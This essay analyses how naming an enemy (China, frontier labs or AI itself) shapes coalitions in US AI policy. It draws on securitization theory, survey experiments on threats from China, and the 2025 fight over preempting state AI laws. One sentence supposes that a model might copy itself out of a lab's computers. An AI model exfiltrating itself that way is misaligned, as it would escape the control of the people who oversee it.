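# How naming an enemy shapes coalitions and outcomes in AI safety governance

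## What adversary framing is and how to judge the coalitions it builds

Adversary framing is the practice of presenting a policy as defence against a named enemy. In American arguments over artificial intelligence, the enemy is usually China, frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), or AI itself. People who want more rules for advanced AI and people who want fewer both use this framing. The people who care about AI can't supply enough votes to pass a bill, and naming a shared enemy is a quick way to recruit people who care about something else. It is less clear that this is a good way to recruit them, because people who join to oppose the enemy may have little interest in the rule and may leave when the enemy changes.

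A law could require frontier labs to protect their models' weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has a working copy of the model. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes a version aimed at China, in which Washington makes the labs tighten their cybersecurity so that China cannot copy their best models. Hawks in Congress would probably back that, and the labs have only modest reason to fight it because it protects their own property. The natural next steps are vetting staff, limiting sales of advanced chips to China, and perhaps spending public money on American data centres. The argument gives labs no reason to slow down and, if anything, gives them a reason to hurry.

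A consumer group could defend the same law by naming the labs as the adversary, arguing that they hold something dangerous, cut corners to ship products, and should be held accountable. That argument appeals to unions, state attorneys general, parents' groups and populists in both parties, and it leads towards audits, fines, liability and whistleblower protections. It also makes the labs opponents of the law. Some of the supporters it attracts may come to dislike the law too, because securing model weights means keeping them secret, and people who distrust a few large companies might prefer that they publish their models.

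A researcher who fears AI itself wants model weights secured so that a model cannot copy itself out of the lab's computers and outsiders cannot run a model that nobody knows how to control. The likely allies are scientists and foreign governments, and the next steps are limits on what anyone may train, with international inspections. The agreement then has to include China, which puts anyone who has spent two years calling China the enemy in an awkward position.

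The allies' aims do overlap. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a weight-security rule passed out of rivalry with China would also keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so people who fear AI would gain something from it too. The allies run into trouble afterwards, when they have to decide what to ask for next.

### How an issue becomes a question of survival

The best-known theory of what naming a threat does in politics comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. *Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, treats security as a type of politics that can apply to almost any subject. An issue outside politics becomes political when governments have to make decisions and spend money on it, under the ordinary rules and with the usual debate. It becomes securitized when someone persuades an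 audience that survival is at stake and the ordinary rules are too slow.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how securitization works. A securitizing actor, normally someone with authority such as a minister or a general, declares that something faces an urgent threat to its existence. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or the climate. An audience, which may be the public, a parliament or a small circle of officials, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, measures that would otherwise look outrageous become legitimate, including secrecy, emergency powers and the use of force. Until then, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

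A senator makes such a move when he argues that China will dominate the United States unless Washington frees American labs from safety rules. The nation is the referent object, and the safety rules are the normal procedure he wants to suspend. A scientist who warns that AI could kill everyone also makes one. Here the referent object is humanity, and the exceptional measure might be a halt to development.

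The theory does not depend on whether the threat is real. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking notes, yet governments since 2001 have suspended civil rights over terrorism and treated road deaths as a fact of life. Setting aside whether a threat is real lets an observer study the warning about China and the warning about AI in the same way. But it is also a serious limitation, because whether AI could escape control is a large part of what people are arguing about, and a real danger tends to produce new evidence for those who warn of it.

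*‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of two decades of scholarship, describes the audience as one of the least developed concepts in the original formulation of securitization theory, and notes that there is seldom just one audience. A government can win a formal mandate without the public's moral support. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq, but Parliament voted for the invasion and it went ahead. The reverse could easily happen in AI policy, with the public accepting the warning and the legislature doing nothing, so a poll on its own is weak evidence that a frame has worked.

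Buzan and his colleagues think securitization should usually be avoided, because they expect it to shut down democratic debate and provoke rivals into arming. Rita Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, objects that whether to avoid it depends on who benefits. The policy may protect what the speaker claimed to be protecting, or it may benefit the speaker, perhaps through a bigger budget or a new reason to exist. Her example of the self-serving kind is American environmental policy under President Clinton, whose officials described environmental dangers as threats to national security but, by her account, failed to act accordingly. The question of who benefits also applies to a lab that invokes China while asking for lighter rules, and to an advocacy group that raises money by warning of extinction.

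Even with these repairs, a critic on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva is at least mostly right that securitization describes a process and falls well short of a full causal theory. It provides terms for describing what a speaker attempts but does not predict which attempts will succeed against an opponent telling a rival story.

### Humanity as the thing to protect

Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) coined "macrosecuritization" for securitization above the level of the single state, which in its widest form aims to protect all of humanity. The two had long argued that security politics is most common at the middle level, among states and similar groups, because such groups easily cast each other as threats and a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole world has trouble finding an audience. A president can ask Congress for emergency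 powers, but no such body exists for humanity, so in practice the appeal has to go to the governments of the great powers one by one, and each is also listening to its own generals. Nathan Sears put rivalry among these powers at the centre of his explanation for why attempts to unite states against dangers to all of humanity have tended to fail.

Naming AI as the enemy therefore has a disadvantage that naming China does not. But a national frame can also help bring about a global one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states gave up their biological weapons programmes because they judged it to be in their national interest, and only later negotiated a convention against such weapons. They also suggest that a government which makes its own labs screen for biological misuse protects foreigners too. They argue that national interest will not lead to cooperation in this way if governments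 care more about beating a rival to powerful AI than about the dangers they share with that rival.

### Threats and risks in 25 American texts

A warning about danger doesn't have to name an enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells borrow a distinction from research on climate policy. Threat-based framing describes direct harm to something valued, usually from an identifiable adversary, and justifies urgent and exceptional measures. Risk-based framing describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins, monitoring and ordinary regulation. In normal politics, people use neither framing and weigh a technology's drawbacks against other things they value.

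A government can order developers of large models to report their training runs and test results without invoking an emergency, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have similar duties. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a system in which a government registers, monitors and controls every AI above a certain capability would probably require somebody to securitize AI first. People who want the stronger measure therefore have a reason to name an enemy, whatever they think of the side effects.

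To see how Americans write about AI, the two researchers collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They drew up thirty codes, or labels, partly from the theory and partly from a first reading, and attached them to passages using the software Atlas.ti. Then they counted how often each code appeared and how often each pair appeared together. These are some of the counts.

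| Code | Times applied | Together with "security" | Together with "regulation" | Together with "militarization" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,135 | 145 | 66 | 27 |
| Threat | 383 | 90 | 7 | 11 |
| Adversary | 255 | 25 | 1 | 18 |

"Adversary" appeared with "security" 25 times but with "regulation" only once, while "risk" appeared with "regulation" 66 times. These counts slightly exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers applied "risk" more than four times as often as "adversary". But if "adversary" had appeared with "regulation" at the same rate as "risk", it would have done so about 15 times. The gap is specific to regulation, since the rates for "security" are fairly close, at roughly 13 per hundred uses of "risk" and 10 per hundred uses of "adversary". "Catastrophic", a word used in warnings about AI itself, appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization".

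Individual documents show the same split. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3% of all codings and "militarization" 1.6%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was set up to advise the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%, and the text mentioned China 696 times.

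These counts show that, in this set of texts, writers who discussed an adversary seldom discussed regulation in the same passage, but they cannot show that naming the adversary pushed regulation out. A national security commission, for example, writes about rivals and armies because that is its job. With 25 texts, one long report can also change a total substantially. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider another explanation, that threat language was more common under the first Trump administration and risk language under Biden, but they lack the material to settle it. Most importantly, the study does not examine votes, laws or coalitions. Its conclusion that risk-based framing allows more lasting and more cooperative policy is a reasonable argument from theory that the counts do not test.

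The texts also show that each enemy can be framed in more than one way. The study classes the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, as a threat-based appeal on behalf of humanity. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, also warn of catastrophe in their statements, but they ask for research and prudent international governance, and the study classes these statements as risk-based. The labs fit this scheme awkwardly, because campaigners against them name an enemy, as in threat-based framing, but very often ask for audits and fines, which are ordinary regulation. Naming an enemy and demanding emergency measures are separate choices, though they often occur together.

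### What a common enemy holds together

The idea that an outside enemy binds a group together is much older than securitization theory. The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave it its classic form in the early twentieth century. He argued that conflict pulls a group's members together and can unite people who otherwise have nothing to do with one another. But he thought conflict could also split a group, because a group under pressure has less room for half-hearted members. A war may therefore be a divided state's last chance to overcome its quarrels, or it may finally break the state apart. He also thought that complete victory could be bad for a group, because the group would lose the enemy that had united it.

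Lewis Coser, an American sociologist, turned Simmel's remarks into a set of propositions in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) and added conditions that later proponents have tended to forget. An outside threat strengthens a group only if its members already think the group is worth preserving and see the threat as aimed at all of them. If half of them think the threat concerns only the other half, it may divide them further. The modern version, that danger from a foreign enemy reduces political division at home, is called the external threat hypothesis, and political scientists have tested it in experiments. Coser's conditions are a reason to doubt in advance that it holds everywhere. Americans can, for example, agree that China is a rival and still disagree along party lines about who is soft on it.

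Ukraine offers a well-documented example of Simmel's point about victory. In November 2004, after a falsified presidential election, up to a million people gathered in the centre of Kyiv to demand a new vote and an end to the government of Leonid Kuchma. The opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, won the new vote. Observers called this the Orange Revolution and assumed the protesters were committed to democracy. In *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution*, Beissinger (2013) tested this assumption with a survey of 1,801 Ukrainian adults from March 2005. It asked how they had voted and whether they had protested, along with some 350 other questions, so he could compare the protesters with everyone else.

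Only 34% of the Orange protesters wanted a multiparty system, and 38% opposed one. A narrow majority opposed privatizing large enterprises, though Yushchenko's party favoured it. Fewer than half wanted Ukraine to orient itself chiefly to the West. Beissinger sorted the protesters by their opinions and found three groups of about equal size: nationalists who favoured the market, nationalists who opposed it, and socialists. All three groups disliked Kuchma, giving him average scores of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10.

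Beissinger calls this a negative coalition, a term he takes from Robert Dix's 1984 work on revolutions in Latin America. Its members disagree on most of the important issues and unite mainly in rejecting one outcome. Once Kuchma was gone, the Orange coalition quickly split, among both its leaders and its supporters. In the 2006 parliamentary elections, the party of Viktor Yanukovych, whom the protesters had kept out of the presidency, came first, and Yushchenko's came a distant third. A second pro-Western coalition formed after the 2007 elections but collapsed after a year, as Riabchuk's *Pluralism by default* records. Yanukovych won the presidency in 2010. Haran's *From Viktor to Viktor* concludes that the revolution produced neither an effective government nor democratic checks and balances.

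The case has limits as a guide to legislation. The survey was retrospective, and some respondents plainly misreported their voting: 62% of those who claimed to have voted said they had chosen Yushchenko, against 52% in the official count. The protesters also shared more than hatred of Kuchma. Ukrainian was the native language of 92% of them, against 31% of the revolution's opponents, and Beissinger attributes much of their turnout to shared language and identity. An alliance of defence hawks and AI safety researchers has no comparable bond. Negative coalitions do not always end badly, however. Beissinger notes that some of the revolutions that ended communism led to lasting democracies, with help from outside incentives.

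The larger difference is that people who overthrow a president must then govern and settle the questions they disagree about, while people who pass a bill only have to agree on the bill. A negative coalition may be well suited to blocking a bill, because its members need not agree on anything else. It is weaker when the job is to write a rule, defend its budget and amend it as the technology changes.

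### Five tests

A coalition is durable if it gets a measure adopted, sees it enforced, and keeps its members after an election or a change in their interests. Five questions help determine whether a coalition meets this definition.

1. Did a government or legislature adopt the measure?
2. Did anyone enforce it?
3. Did it outlast an election, or a change of policy at the top?
4. Did the members of the coalition stay?
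5. Did support divide by party?

Adoption is the simplest of these, and checking for it helps avoid mistaking attention for success. In a later paper, Floyd proposes a similar standard for securitization, which succeeds only when someone names a threat, the relevant people then change what they do, and they justify the change by that threat. For a coalition that wants to stop a measure, the equivalent of adoption is the measure's defeat. Enforcement is harder to observe, because an agency can neglect a law without announcing it, and a law that has produced no fines may be unenforced or working perfectly.

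Survival is a demanding test, and risk-based framing does not automatically help a measure pass it. Biden's executive order, the most regulatory of the documents described above, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Executive orders are easy to revoke, and a statute with the same language might have lasted longer, so any judgment of a measure's survival should weigh its legal form as well as the enemy it names. The test cannot yet be applied to a law that has not been through an election.

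Whether members stayed depends partly on why they joined. A chip company may support a rule while the rule hurts its competitor, then oppose it a year later. A politician may stop opposing an enemy because the president is now on good terms with it. Such departures are better evidence about an adversary frame than defeats are, because a coalition can lose a vote for lack of money or a majority no matter which enemy it named.

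Partisan division needs two measures. Preference polarization is the distance between the parties' positions on a policy. Affective polarization is how much supporters of one party dislike and distrust the other, which pollsters often gauge by asking people to rate both parties from 0 to 100. The two can move separately. A common enemy might bring Republicans and Democrats together in a majority for keeping advanced chips from China without making them dislike each other any less. That may be enough to pass one bill, but it is a weaker basis for keeping the law, because once voters see a policy as belonging to one party, dislike of that party is reason enough for the other side to repeal it.

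## Experiments on whether a threat from China unites Americans

The political scientists Bafumi and Parent predicted in 2012 that partisan conflict would ease as China grew strong enough to challenge the United States. In 2019 the columnist David Brooks wrote in *The New York Times* that Americans would pull together once they saw how dangerous China was. Both were applying the external threat hypothesis. If it holds, arguing for AI rules by pointing to China should win votes from both parties. It should also reduce the parties' dislike of each other, which would make them less eager to repeal each other's laws.

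The usual evidence that a foreign threat unites Americans is the Cold War. Congress was fairly bipartisan on foreign policy while the Soviet Union existed and became more partisan after it collapsed. But in the same period the South was moving to the Republican Party, Congress was changing its rules in ways that rewarded party discipline, and the news media were splitting along party lines. Rachel Myrick also argues in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) that scholars derived the hypothesis from the Soviet case and then tested it on the same case, so the test was very likely to support it. She looked for evidence elsewhere, in three separate studies.

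### Information and identity

Myrick distinguishes two mechanisms through which a threat could unite the parties. In the information mechanism, a hostile act abroad shows politicians how serious a problem is. For example, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 gave new evidence to senators who had doubted that the Soviet Union was aggressive. The intelligence agencies also report to the president, so he knows more about any crisis than opposition politicians, who therefore tend to support him or keep quiet. Voters hear the leaders of both parties say similar things and form similar views of the enemy. This would reduce preference polarization, at least on questions about that country.

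Under the identity mechanism, a threat to America might remind Democrats and Republicans that they are all Americans, so that they think of each other as fellow citizens first. This would reduce affective polarization. Dominic Tierney made a similar argument in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Does America Need an Enemy?* (2016), which partly blames the country's discord on the lack of a foreign threat. He cites research showing that people very quickly sort themselves into "us" and "them", whether at a football match or in a war.

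### Speeches in Congress and presidential approval

To test the information mechanism, Myrick needed to measure how far apart the parties were on each adversary over time. Recorded votes are too rare for this. Between 2000 and 2015, the United States went through four nuclear crises with North Korea, and Congress held only 18 recorded votes on the country, but its members gave 4,468 speeches that mentioned it. So she extracted speeches from the *Congressional Record* from 1873 onwards about thirty countries that had triggered a security crisis for the United States, 71 crises in all. She then trained a program to predict each speaker's party from the words alone. The further its accuracy rises above the 50% expected by chance, the more differently Republicans and Democrats talk about the country. The measure seems to pick up real disputes, since the program did especially well on Libya after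 the attack on the American consulate in Benghazi and on Iraq around the troop surge of 2007.

On average, the program guessed correctly about 73% of the time. When Myrick compared each country's crisis years with its calmer years, a crisis lowered that figure by 1.2 percentage points. When she also accounted for changes in how partisan Congress was overall, the drop shrank to 0.8 points and was hard to distinguish from zero. Results were similar for violent crises and for crises with the Soviet Union. The unifying effect was clearest early in the twentieth century, although that finding is based on a handful of crises before 1940, and speech has been slightly more partisan during recent crises. Speech is an indirect measure of unity, because two senators can vote for the same sanctions while blaming different presidents for the crisis, and the program would count that as division.

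In the second study, Myrick looked for rally effects, the jumps in a president's popularity that often follow a foreign crisis. Pollsters don't ask people how they feel about the other party often enough to measure changes during a crisis, so she used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president. This gap closely tracks the standard measure of affective polarization (the correlation is 0.87). During a crisis, the gap in net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) narrowed by about 8 points. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant. Election years widened the gap by about 12 points. The effects of violent crises lasted somewhat longer, so a large enough shock may have a greater effect.

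The attacks of 11 September 2001 were probably the closest equivalent to the Soviet threat in recent decades, and they united Americans for a time. But within two years, the approval gap and the partisanship of speeches about adversaries had both reached their highest levels yet in Myrick's data.

### A warning from Trump or from experts

Myrick's third study examined the threat from China, a long-term rival, rather than a passing crisis. It was a survey experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth, the control group, read nothing. The others read a summary of the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, which warned of Chinese military expansion, spying on US citizens, and cyberattacks that could disrupt electricity or gas supplies. Half of them learned that the report came from nonpartisan experts, and half learned that it came from the Trump administration and saw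 a picture of the president. Both descriptions were accurate, because career analysts write the assessment and a presidential appointee presents it. Some versions also included a sentence about a coming "ideological battle" over democracy and human rights, since a threat to American values ought to stir national identity more than a threat to energy supplies.

The experts' warning brought the parties closer on whether China was a threat. In the control group, Republicans were about half a point more worried than Democrats on a seven-point scale. Among people who read the experts' warning, the gap was a third as large. When the same warning came from Trump, Republicans became more worried but Democrats did not, and the gap grew to about a full point.

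Agreeing on the danger did not lead the parties to agree on using military force against China. The warning raised support for force but brought the parties no closer together, even when it came from experts. When it came from Trump, the gap between them grew by about nine percentage points, roughly doubling.

The warning also had no clear effect on how the two sides felt about each other. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, people in the control group rated their own party 53 degrees above the other one. Reading about China lowered that gap by about two degrees, with a margin of error of roughly four. The true effect could therefore be anything from a fall of six or seven degrees to a slight rise, and even a fall of seven would leave most of the gap. The sentence about ideology made no difference.

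Donald Trump was the only politician in the experiment, so it is unclear whether Democrats who ignored his warning were ignoring Republicans in general or only him.

### The same warning in 2023

In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu repeated the experiment in September 2023 and added a Democratic messenger. The 3,335 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, read either nothing or a warning about China from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. The warning was close to Myrick's, but Yeung and Xu replaced the point about cyberattacks with one about Chinese subsidies and trade policy, because both administrations had made that point.

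They asked how far people supported higher military spending, less scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial help for American companies in strategic industries. They did not ask about military force. To measure affective polarization, they used the thermometer and also asked how often people trusted the other party to do what is right for the country, how they would feel about having its supporters as friends, neighbours or in-laws, and how well words such as "honest" and "selfish" described those supporters.

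The table shows 24 estimates of how much a warning changed respondents' views, one for each combination of four policies, three messengers and two parties. The estimates are in points on a five-point scale, adjusted for respondents' backgrounds and political outlook. In each pair, the first figure is for Democrats and the second is for Republicans.

| Policy | Warning from Biden | Warning from Trump | Warning from experts |
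|---|---|---|---|
| More military spending | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| Less scientific exchange | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.06 |
| Less trade | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| Help for strategic industries | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.31 | 0.34 / 0.19 |

None of the 24 estimates is negative, as some would be if Democrats had recoiled from Trump as the messenger or Republicans from Biden. This result is weaker than it sounds because five of the twelve Republican estimates are too small to distinguish from zero. The messenger may still matter a little. On all four policies, Democrats moved further for Biden than for Trump, and Republicans moved further for Trump than for Biden. Most of these differences are individually small enough to be chance, but their consistent direction is at least suggestive.

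Yeung and Xu compared how far Democrats and Republicans moved in each of the 12 pairs to see whether the parties had come closer together. Only one difference was statistically significant. Biden's warning moved Democrats 0.24 points further than Republicans towards restricting scientific exchange (p = 0.03). Democrats had been less supportive to begin with, so the gap between the parties narrowed.

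This is weak evidence of convergence. Even if no warning had changed any gap, 12 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). That figure is rough because the same people answered all four questions, so the tests are not fully independent. Without the adjustments for background, the experts' warning also narrows the gap on trade by a statistically significant amount. The warnings may narrow some gaps, but a finding that depends on which adjustments the researchers make is too weak to justify a campaign.

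Trump's warning appeared to widen the gap on military spending by 0.20 points, as one would expect from Myrick's results, though the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Given the margin of error, the true widening could be as much as 0.4 points, about the size of the whole gap in the control group. The finding of "no significant divergence" therefore does not rule out a fair amount of divergence on that question.

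On affective polarization the two experiments agree. None of Yeung and Xu's four measures fell by a statistically significant amount, whoever gave the warning.

### Two parties moving in step

Both parties can become more hawkish while the gap between them stays the same. Suppose 40% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans want to ban sales of a certain technology to China. An alarming report comes out, and support rises by 15 points in each party, to 55% and 75%. The gap is still 20 points, so preference polarization has not changed. But if the parties are the same size, total support has risen from 50% to 65%, and a Democratic member of Congress who votes for the ban now has most of her party's voters behind her. The ban is much more likely to pass, even though the parties' views are no closer together and their members need not like each other any better.

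Something similar seems to have happened between the two experiments. Among people who read no warning, average agreement that China is a threat rose from 4.2 in 2019 to 5.1 in 2023 for Democrats, and from 4.7 to 5.7 for Republicans. The researchers recruited through different survey companies, so differences between the samples may explain some of the rise. Still, both parties moved by about a point, and the gap between them hardly changed.

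### Why the two experiments disagree

Yeung and Xu mainly credit that shift. By 2023 the leaders of both parties described China as a threat, and voters who already believe a claim have little reason to reject it because of who repeats it. One strong Democrat in their survey said they did not trust much that came from the Trump administration but added, "I do find this report credible".

They also argue that Biden was speaking against type. Democrats have a reputation for being softer on foreign rivals, so a Democratic president who warns about China may be more believable, as an oil executive warning about climate change would be. Their results fit this explanation less well. A warning against type should especially persuade the other party, but Biden moved Republicans about as far as the nonpartisan experts did, and less far than Trump did on every policy. It also cannot explain, as the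 consensus on China can, why Trump's warning no longer clearly split the parties, since warning about China was never against type for him.

A third possibility is that the results differed because the questions did, since trade and research links are milder subjects than war. Yeung and Xu reply that their policies initially divided the parties about as much as Myrick's did, with gaps of 0.4 to 0.5 points in their control group compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for her three most aggressive options. Their reply is fair but may be incomplete, because Democrats who accepted military force in 2019 did so under Trump, a sitting president they distrusted, and he was out of office in 2023. Both experiments asked in the same words whether China is a threat, but that question doesn't settle the matter either. The 2023 warnings did not measurably raise the threat ratings in either party, possibly because the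 ratings were already so high.

If consensus is the right explanation, a warning about an enemy works across party lines mainly after the leaders of both parties have agreed on the enemy. *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) reached a similar conclusion through a series of survey experiments. A vivid description of a foreign threat did not reduce polarization by itself. According to Yeung and Xu's account of the work, it could reduce affective polarization when readers also learned that Democratic and Republican leaders agreed on how serious the Chinese threat was. Tierney had argued in 2016 that America lacked a unifying enemy, but these later experiments suggest that an enemy alone is not enough to unite Americans.

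### Stronger national feeling without a truce

For the identity mechanism to work, a threat has to strengthen national identity, and stronger national identity has to soften feelings towards the other party. Nicholas Sambanis and Amber Hye-Yon Lee examined both steps in *Does External Threat Bring the Nation Together?* (2025), an experiment that varied how much foreign threat Americans felt. According to PoliSciData's summary, *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility*, people who encountered the threat identified more strongly with the nation, even in such a polarized country. But the change showed up mainly as hostility to the foreign group and much less as affection for fellow Americans. It also did not generally weaken people's attachment to their party, so long as they saw no conflict between being a good partisan and being a good American.

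This may explain why feeling thermometer ratings barely changed in the other experiments. A Republican can feel more American after reading about China and see that as another reason to be a Republican.

*An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* found that exposure to a common enemy can also increase political polarization. The proposed explanation is that a reminder of the enemy may also remind people that they suspect the other party of siding with it, so they stop seeing that party as properly American. Earlier studies that reduced partisan hostility by appealing to national identity mostly used pleasant reminders, such as Fourth of July celebrations, which don't raise that suspicion.

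### When the president acts

Myrick's book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) looks beyond warnings to what happens when a president acts. She describes one of its experiments in an interview, *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026). Before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to imagine a crisis with a foreign adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half imagined Trump, and all of them read how the president responded. People tended to approve of the response when the president was from their own party and disapprove of the same response when the president was from the other party. The effect was stronger among strong partisans.

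This is compatible with Yeung and Xu. Voters may accept the other party's warning about an enemy, and even support a tougher policy, but still object when that party's president carries it out. Myrick sees the same pattern in public opinion on the war with Iran that began in 2026. A large majority of Republicans supported the war and a large majority of Democrats opposed it, even though military intervention in the Middle East fits badly with the programme Trump campaigned on.

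Her main case study, also about Iran, shows how this can affect an agreement. Few people in either American party saw Iran as a friend when President Obama negotiated limits on its nuclear programme, and some in the White House expected moderate Republicans to support a deal. But the 2016 presidential primaries were approaching, and Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal. Obama concluded the agreement in 2015 without bipartisan support, and Trump withdrew from it. Myrick asks whether a bipartisan agreement would have lasted longer, but doesn't claim to know.

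She is less pessimistic about some other subjects. Congress still tends to cooperate on sanctions, defence spending, human rights abroad, and investment in technological competition with rival powers, though members argue about where the money should go. That list is more encouraging for people who want to subsidise American AI than for people who want to regulate American AI companies.

### What carries over to rules on AI

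Neither China experiment included a question about AI. The nearest questions were Yeung and Xu's on scientific exchange and help for strategic industries. After a warning about China, support for these policies in both parties either rose or stayed about the same. Limits on selling advanced chips to China are a similar kind of measure, so a warning could plausibly increase support for them too. The effect on rules requiring American labs to test their models or report accidents is harder to predict, because a voter who becomes more worried about China might decide that the labs need closer supervision or that they need to be left alone to win. The experiments don't show which is more likely, and Myrick's respondents had trouble agreeing on a response even when it was aimed directly at China.

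The evidence applies even less well to the other two adversaries, the labs and AI itself. The labs are American companies, so naming them gives Americans no foreign group to unite against. AI is closer to an outside threat, but it may motivate people less than a foreign government does. The National Interest's *Does America Need an Enemy?*, another printing of Tierney's essay, reports psychologists' finding that a danger with a responsible agent, such as the Soviet Union, motivates people more than an impersonal one, such as global warming. Voters might see a system that pursues its own goals as an agent, or they might see AI as impersonal, like the weather. None of these experiments tested which view they take.

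Both experiments measured people's opinions in the same sitting in which they read a few alarming sentences, but a bill can take months to pass and a law has to stay in force for years. The rally effects in Myrick's Gallup data halved within a week or two. A group that passes an AI law by warning about China should therefore assume that the two parties will dislike each other as much as before, and should expect an attempt at repeal when the other party takes power.

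## The race with China as an argument against state AI laws

Since May 2025, the Trump administration, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the AI industry have tried repeatedly to stop American states from regulating AI. Their best-known argument is that state laws would let China overtake the United States. They want preemption, a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Preemption would matter a lot because Congress has passed no general law on AI and many of the rules developers complain about come from the states.

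The experiments on warnings about China did not show whether people who fear China would want American labs supervised more closely or left alone, but members of Congress have had to choose between the two.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told him that the United States was ahead but China was not far behind, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Altman also said he could hardly imagine how his company would comply with fifty different sets of rules. Cruz suggested a pause on state AI laws, and on 22 May the House passed a ten-year one as part of President Trump's bill of tax and spending cuts.

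Republican leaders were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if every provision bears directly on the budget. The Senate version therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. Cruz's committee described this money as a new, optional $500 million programme. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the wording held $42 billion of broadband funding hostage.

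Supporters in Congress often talked about China. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for the subject, said "We have to beat China" and listed the right regulatory structure among four things the country needed to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that regulation by fifty states had "national security implications", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

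The businesses behind the moratorium talked about China much less. Cruz's staff published eleven statements of support in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee’s AI*. The committee's introduction includes the line about beating China, but only one of the statements, from a group representing startups, mentions China. Five others refer to American leadership or competitiveness, and the remaining five mention none of these. Five of the eleven use the word "patchwork" to describe differing state laws. A press release is a small and selective sample, but this one suggests that many backers mainly wanted to avoid the cost of complying with those laws.

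The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, legislators from all fifty states, unions, and parents whose children had died after harm online. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed it. The governors' letter to Congress is the clearest evidence of how little the China argument moved them. The Republican Governors (2025) wrote that AI was "the next front in industrial competition" with adversaries like Communist China, and boasted that their states had banned Chinese-affiliated companies from owning farmland and property near military bases. They supported Trump's goal of American dominance in AI but denied that it required giving up state laws on deepfakes, copyright and chatbots that pose as people. They also objected to Congress burying such a large change in a budget bill.

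Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the ban. They agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws protecting children, along with Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. Critics pointed out that states still could not have enforced an exempt law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after four in the morning on 1 July, with Cruz voting in favour (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who also opposed Trump's broader bill, cast the only vote against.

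The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it, and Cruz claimed the deal would have "passed easily" had Blackburn kept to it. Even Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and fought the moratorium, said it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. So there may well have been a majority for some version of preemption that weekend. If there was, Cruz had built it with exemptions meant to protect children and country singers, because his warnings about China, which dated back to May, had not been enough.

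### A second defeat, in the defence bill

Trump revived the race argument in November, when he posted on his social network that the country needed one federal standard instead of fifty state regimes. He added, "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race." Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reports that he suggested putting the measure into the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets defence policy each year. Congress treats that bill as one it has to pass, so a controversial provision has a better chance inside it than alone. The bill also suited an argument about national security.

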